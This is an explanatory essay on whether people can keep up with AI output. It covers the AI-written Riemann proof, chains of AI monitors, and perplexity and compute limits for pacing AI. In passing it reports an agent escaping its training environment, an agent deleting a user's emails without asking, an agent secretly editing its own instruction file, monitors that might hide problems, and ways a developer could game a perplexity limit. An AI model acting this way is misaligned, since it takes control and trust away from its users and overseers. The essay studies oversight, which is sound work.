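Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains nothing. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would want to know the answer, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood why it was true.

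The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to Alpöge's announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute considers the proof historic but won't award the prize for formal verification alone. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

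In June, before most of these results appeared, an interdisciplinary group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of professional guidelines. De Toffoli and Duede quote two of them, "adhere to principles of open science" and "affirm the humanity of authorship", and report that many people think AI companies have ignored them. The Riemann proof only partly meets the first guideline. Anyone can download and check the code, but outsiders couldn't repeat the search with the internal model Alpöge used. The second is harder to apply, because the proof's human author says he hasn't mastered much of it.

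### What people have extracted from the Riemann proof

Attempts to explain the proof began within hours. An illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

1. Number theory provides an upper bound. In certain ranges of x, which can start as far out as anyone likes, a particular combination of sums over primes stays below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε is as small as anyone likes.
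2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in those sums that is incompatible with the bound, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each remaining zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore imply one with real part 0.6, which step 2 rules out. Every remaining zero must have real part exactly ½.

Mathematicians understand steps 2 and 3 well, and computers have checked them separately with the bound as an assumption. The hard part is proving the bound.

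Maier gives the main idea behind it. In the twentieth century, Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes five times over at every point of some set, the set can have at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times over. Claude suggested imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another. The number of links grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum of length 10,000 would need about 100 links.

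Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written the most detailed guide so far, with the help of three AI systems. A 164-page first version appeared the day after the proof, and a 265-page second version appeared a day later (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The second version deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical language. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to rely on Lean for them.

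Other people tried to shorten the code. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes a volunteer project that tried to delete everything the final theorems didn't use. This would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers learned that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A specialist who already knows those theories could skip much of it.

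On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite made with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. Rubinstein's team checked it the next day, and all six checkers accepted it. Jay applies the original ratio of pages to lines and estimates that a written version might take under 1,300 pages. That assumes the original would take 250,000 pages. If it would take 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because condensed code fits more mathematics into each line.

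The rewrite supports a suggestion by Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on program understanding in the 1980s. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he proposes that an obscure AI proof may have an equivalent that is easier to understand, and that smaller versions tend to be easier. He measures size relative to a shared library, so familiar concepts don't add to it. However, Sernau's team also released a readable edition, with explanations and a clearer structure, that has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one. Removing repetition probably helps readers up to a point, after which further shortening makes the proof harder to follow.

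On 2 December, the mathematician Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's rewrite. The derivation needs the average of a sum over primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz states that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could explain how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but their published explanations still relied on Lean for the bound itself.

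Automated guides to the proof need more caution. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's files, uses a classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador presents a similar automatically generated map and warns that he isn't a mathematician. He reports that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, although many people had expected it to. If he is right, experts already understand most of the parts separately, which should make the whole proof easier to learn.

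AI also wrote some of the explanations. Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 produce *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an illustrated introduction for general readers with a chapter on the proof. Idrissi finds that language models spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. The prose draft of the Riemann proof had the same fault. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Unlike the grid engineers, readers of these guides can check any doubtful step against a proof that is known to be correct.

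### Why a proof is easier to accept than a power grid

The Riemann proof is the best example so far of checking in place of understanding. Within about a day, people who couldn't explain the argument had established that it was correct. McBurnett went further with OpenAI's October results, checking that all the formal proofs were internally consistent without understanding any of them.

But proofs are unusually well suited to this. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement that fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the question was worth answering. Its truth doesn't depend on the weather, equipment or how people behave, so nobody had to model the outside world. Even in mathematics, these conditions don't always hold. In November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of OpenAI's October results. Each new theorem also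 needs somebody to confirm that its formal statement means what its authors say it does.

The case matters to people who want systems to keep their observers learning, because it shows how quickly even an expert can fall behind. Alpöge chose the direction, and within weeks Claude was using mathematics that he hadn't mastered. But a rule against releasing anything people can't follow would probably have slowed the explanation down, since Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz could start work because the proof was public. An unread proof endangers nobody while they study it. The Clay Institute's approach suits mathematics better, since it lets people use the theorem now and still gives them a reason to explain it. It would suit the grid less well, because the city would be running on the unexplained rules in the meantime.

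The case only weakly supports the view that machine output will exceed human understanding. Most of the proof's seventeen million lines came from how Claude had written it and from background theory that Lean's library lacked. The arithmetic bound might still take years to explain, but twelve days of work can't show that people will never understand it.

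## Whether human understanding can keep pace with faster systems

People could lose track of an open-ended system even if they were capable of understanding every artifact it produced, because it keeps producing new ones and these might arrive faster than people could study them. By contrast, mathematicians could take as long as they liked to study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof wouldn't change in the meantime.

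Hughes and colleagues picture people and AI as one system in which AI builds on its own output, people learn from AI, AI learns from people, and people build on one another's work. A learnability constraint can last only if people learn from AI about as fast as AI builds on its own output.

### Sixty thousand pages

Someone reading difficult technical material carefully might manage 10 pages a working day. If a written proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 60,000 pages, one reader would need 6,000 working days, or 24 years at 250 days a year. Fifty readers who divided it evenly would finish in 120 working days, about half a year, but each would have read only 1,200 pages, or 2% of the total, so no one would know the whole proof.

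Half a year is a reasonable wait for one famous proof, but if a system produced something equally long every month, keeping up would take 288 full-time readers.

The amount to read may also grow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for three and a half years, the time horizon would reach about 80,000 hours, the length of a person's working life.

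The trend could speed up or slow down. METR also studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Time horizons don't measure how much people have to study, however. A long search can end in a short answer, as it does when someone factors a large number. What matters is how fast the study itself grows. Suppose that each year the study needed for a system's output grows by a factor g, the number of readers by a factor r, and the amount each reader can learn in an hour by a factor c. People who are keeping up now will continue to do so if

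r × c ≥ g.

If the hours people need to understand a system's new output grow tenfold each year (g = 10) and the number of readers doubles, explanations have to become five times as efficient each year. After three years, a lesson that now takes an hour would have to take 29 seconds. If g is 1.5, a city could keep up by increasing its number of engineers by 50% each year. A developer could estimate g by recording how many hours people need to understand each new artifact.

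### Machines that compress and teach

Machines can make material much shorter. Anthropic's rewrite of the Riemann proof appeared within five days and cut the code by a factor of about 220. But if material grows tenfold a year, making it F times shorter offsets only log₁₀ F years of growth, which is about 2.3 years for a factor of 220. The readable edition, which is longer, offsets about 1.8 years. For people to keep up indefinitely, machines would have to shorten the material further every year, and eventually a shorter version has to leave out something important.

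A person who studies a summary learns only what the person or program that wrote it kept. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that ran short of working memory and condensed its record of earlier instructions. The condensed version omitted the user's instruction to ask before acting, so the agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A summary of a control rule could lose an exception in the same way, because an exception that rarely matters seems safe to cut.

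Good teaching gives people more than a summary does, because they can apply what they learn to new cases. If machines kept getting better at teaching, c would also rise every year. This is still mostly a hope, because the model-written explanations that Ai and colleagues tested in 2025 taught people no more than studying alone did.

### Dividing the work among people

Nobody knows every part of an airliner. Engineers know their own parts in detail and roughly what the neighbouring parts do. The fifty readers could work the same way. If each wrote a five-page summary for the others, everyone could read all 250 pages in another 25 working days. Each reader would then know 1,200 pages in detail and the rest from summaries that condense every 240 pages into one.

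Readers are most likely to miss errors that span two people's shares. If a flaw depends on two pages chosen at random, there is about a 1 in 50 chance that the same person has read both. Organisers could improve the odds by giving related pages to the same person, but in an unfamiliar design, the readers may not yet know which pages are related. Sheth and colleagues warn that the parts of an open-ended system may each behave well alone but badly together, especially as they keep adapting to one another.

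The group also loses knowledge when people leave. If readers stay for ten years on average, five of the fifty leave each year, and together they take detailed knowledge of 6,000 pages with them. Training their replacements would use about 5% of the group's time. The group can spare that time if the material stays the same, but less easily if it is growing tenfold a year.

The formal definition allows the observer to be a group, so a sequence can remain learnable for fifty people as a group after it stops being learnable for any one of them. But oversight requires someone who can combine what the members know. For example, a reader who notices something odd on page 14,000 must be able to find the colleague who knows why it matters.

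### Knowing the main idea

People can also learn the strategy behind a result and leave the details to a checker, as mathematicians have done so far with the hardest part of the Riemann proof. This is probably the best way to keep up in mathematics, because a one-page strategy can cover a proof of any length. People who know the strategy can say what the result depends on and may be able to use the idea elsewhere, but they can't tell whether the details are right without the checker.

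The method is riskier for the power grid. A control rule's main idea might be to move electricity use from the evening to the night. That summary could be accurate on 364 days of the year but leave out the day when the rule cuts off a hospital, and no checker covers everything that could go wrong in a city.

The rule might also work for a reason other than the stated idea. Engineers could test the idea by using it to predict what will happen when conditions change. If the rule works by moving demand to the night, it should help less when factories start running night shifts. If it helps just as much, the engineers have learned the wrong idea.

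### A chain of AI observers

People could oversee an AI system through a chain of progressively weaker ones. Each model would monitor the next stronger one, and the weakest would be one that people can follow.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would work. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and use Elo ratings to predict who wins. In their framework, skill at the game rises with general ability, but only between a floor, where a model is too weak to play, and a ceiling, where more ability stops helping. They fitted this framework to four games between language models, then calculated how often a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

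| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the system gets stronger. These games are short and artificial, so the figures don't predict how well a real laboratory would do. But the large differences between games suggest that how people set up oversight matters a great deal, as well as the size of the gap.

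A simplified calculation shows why extra observers help only up to a point. With Elo ratings, a player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). Suppose a chain divides a 400-point gap into n equal links, and that the overseer at each link has an advantage worth a points, perhaps because it can inspect the other model's reasoning. If the links fail independently, the whole chain holds with probability

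[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

| Links in the chain | No advantage (a = 0) | Large advantage (a = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If overseers have no advantage, each would catch an equally strong model only half the time, so every link added to the chain of oversight weakens it. If they have a large advantage, two links work better than one, but more than two add chances to fail. Developers would therefore gain more from improving each overseer than from adding overseers. In practice, the links may not fail independently, because models with similar training may miss the same things.

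People at the end of the chain know what the last observer reported and very little about the artifact itself. They can question that observer, but if a model earlier in the chain missed a problem or hid one, they will receive a reassuring report.

AI observers also need good judgment about what to report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last. For now, people should probably choose the questions and use AI observers to look for answers.

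### Slowing the system to human speed

If people can't learn fast enough by any of these methods, developers could slow the system down. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to the file that guides its behaviour. People noticed the agent behaving differently only after two weeks, when the job could have run 14 times. If each change had needed a person's approval, the agent would have had to wait after proposing the first one.

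A developer could apply the same rule to an open-ended system, letting it build on an artifact only after people have shown they understand it. The system would then improve no faster than people learn. This is the most reliable way to keep people learning, but it also slows the system the most, because the system sits idle while they study. A complexity budget would instead limit how much each artifact may differ from the last.

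In November 2026, OpenAI proposed slowing the development of the most capable models across the industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on shared limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard. Eight days later, on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

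Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their reasoning resembles the case for learnability. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

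*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They do say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

With adjustable limits, governments could act early and correct the level later. This would help because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, when they respond to open-ended systems, governments have to balance gathering information against the risk that harmful artifacts become entrenched.

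### What perplexity measures

OpenAI proposes to measure how capable models are by their perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

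OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A limit set 0.078 below the current level would take about three and a half years to reach at the old rate, but only six months at the new one. People would therefore have much less time to prepare for each limit than the older data suggest.

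A limit on perplexity wouldn't limit how hard a system's output is for people to understand. Perplexity and learnability both depend on prediction loss, but perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing text, while learnability depends on how well a person predicts the model's output. A model could become much better at predicting text without people becoming any worse at following what it produces.

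A perplexity limit wouldn't necessarily keep AI systems understandable. It wouldn't apply to AlphaZero, which doesn't predict text, yet grandmasters struggled to follow some of AlphaZero's ideas. DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read, and the more readable R1 from the same base model, so a limit on the base model's perplexity would apply equally to both. A strict limit might even make output harder to understand if it ruled out a model that explained things better.

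The standard developers must meet before crossing a limit is more relevant to learnability. Pachocki wants them to show that they can understand and monitor AI behaviour. But developers could be confident that the grid system wasn't deceiving anyone even if no engineer understood the control rules it wrote. To protect learnability, the standard would also have to require tests of what people can learn from the system's artifacts.

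### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

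*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

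If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after this first stage of training.

Kaplan also worries that developers could evade a limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, though they might miss subtler ones.

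A third objection is that a perplexity limit would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also made the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment unintelligible. The limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that most needs a learnability constraint.

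Even if everyone respected the limit, it might not slow systems to human speed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A time horizon that would otherwise grow tenfold in a year would grow about threefold. That would give people more time, but they would still have to learn much faster every year.

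Kaplan would add measures of a fully trained model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and have outside auditors working inside each company check them. This would be harder to evade than a single number. But none of these measures tests what people can learn from a model's output, so they would not detect a loss of learnability.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, because it would provide more time and could be a first step towards better rules. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once if the limit ended. Similarly, if an open-ended system kept inventing designs during a year-long pause in releases, engineers could face a year's worth of designs on the day the pause ended.

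*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, rather than limiting the models themselves. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check these reports. In one example, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Companies could use part of that increase to make outputs easier to understand, which would help people learn faster while the system slowed down.

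### When a rival skips the rule

A developer that slows down so that people can understand its system may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. At METR's doubling rate, the rival's time horizon grows by about 21% while the developer waits a month for people to study an artifact. If study doubled the time every improvement took, the rival's time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, while the developer's would grow about threefold.

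OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Pachocki thinks that any company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to those that don't, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026).

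Here are invented profits for a developer that can keep or skip a learnability rule:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the rule | 8 | 4 |
| Developer skips the rule | 10 | 5 |

The developer earns more by skipping the rule, whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the same choice, both skip it and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept it.

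The table leaves out everyone except the two developers. While the rule is voluntary, the careful developer's owners pay for it. If it applied to every developer, customers would bear some of the burden through higher prices and slower improvements. If nobody follows it, some of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from either company, such as hospital patients in a blackout.

An enforced penalty could maintain compliance with the rule. With these numbers, the expected penalty for skipping the rule has to exceed 2, so if auditors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4. But a learnability rule would be hard to enforce. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily prepare a shared set of text to compare models' perplexity, but testing whether people can learn from a system requires human participants and new questions, and a delayed test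 takes weeks.

Access to the companies would make this easier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for AI legislation that include embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could pick random artifacts, including ones the company never released, and test whether people can learn from them.

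Large customers could also impose this requirement without waiting for an international agreement. A city could refuse to buy any control rule for its power grid until its own engineers had passed a test on the rule. That would protect the grid, but the city might pay more for electricity than a neighbour that bought rules nobody understood.

### Whether customers will pay for understanding

Some might reply that no penalty is needed because customers will pay for output they can understand. With the profits above, an extra 2 or more from such customers would make keeping the rule worthwhile for a developer, just as a penalty would.

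Customers sometimes have good reasons to pay more for a system they can understand. An engineer who has to restore power at three in the morning needs to know how the system works, and a company that may have to defend a decision in court needs to be able to explain it. In the chess experiments, programs that adapted to their weaker partners also won more games with them, so customers might choose a compatible system for its results alone.

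But customers often can't tell whether they understand a product. After Wen and colleagues trained models to win people's approval, readers accepted more of the models' wrong answers. Customers might therefore pay for explanations that only seem clear. Customers who can test a product directly may not pay for understanding at all. For example, someone who wants smaller files doesn't need to know how a compression program works.

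Customers also have little reason to pay for explanations of designs that never go on sale, even though learnability depends on the whole sequence of designs. An open-ended system may go through hundreds of intermediate designs before it produces one that a company can sell, and engineers might need to study some of them to understand where the system is heading.
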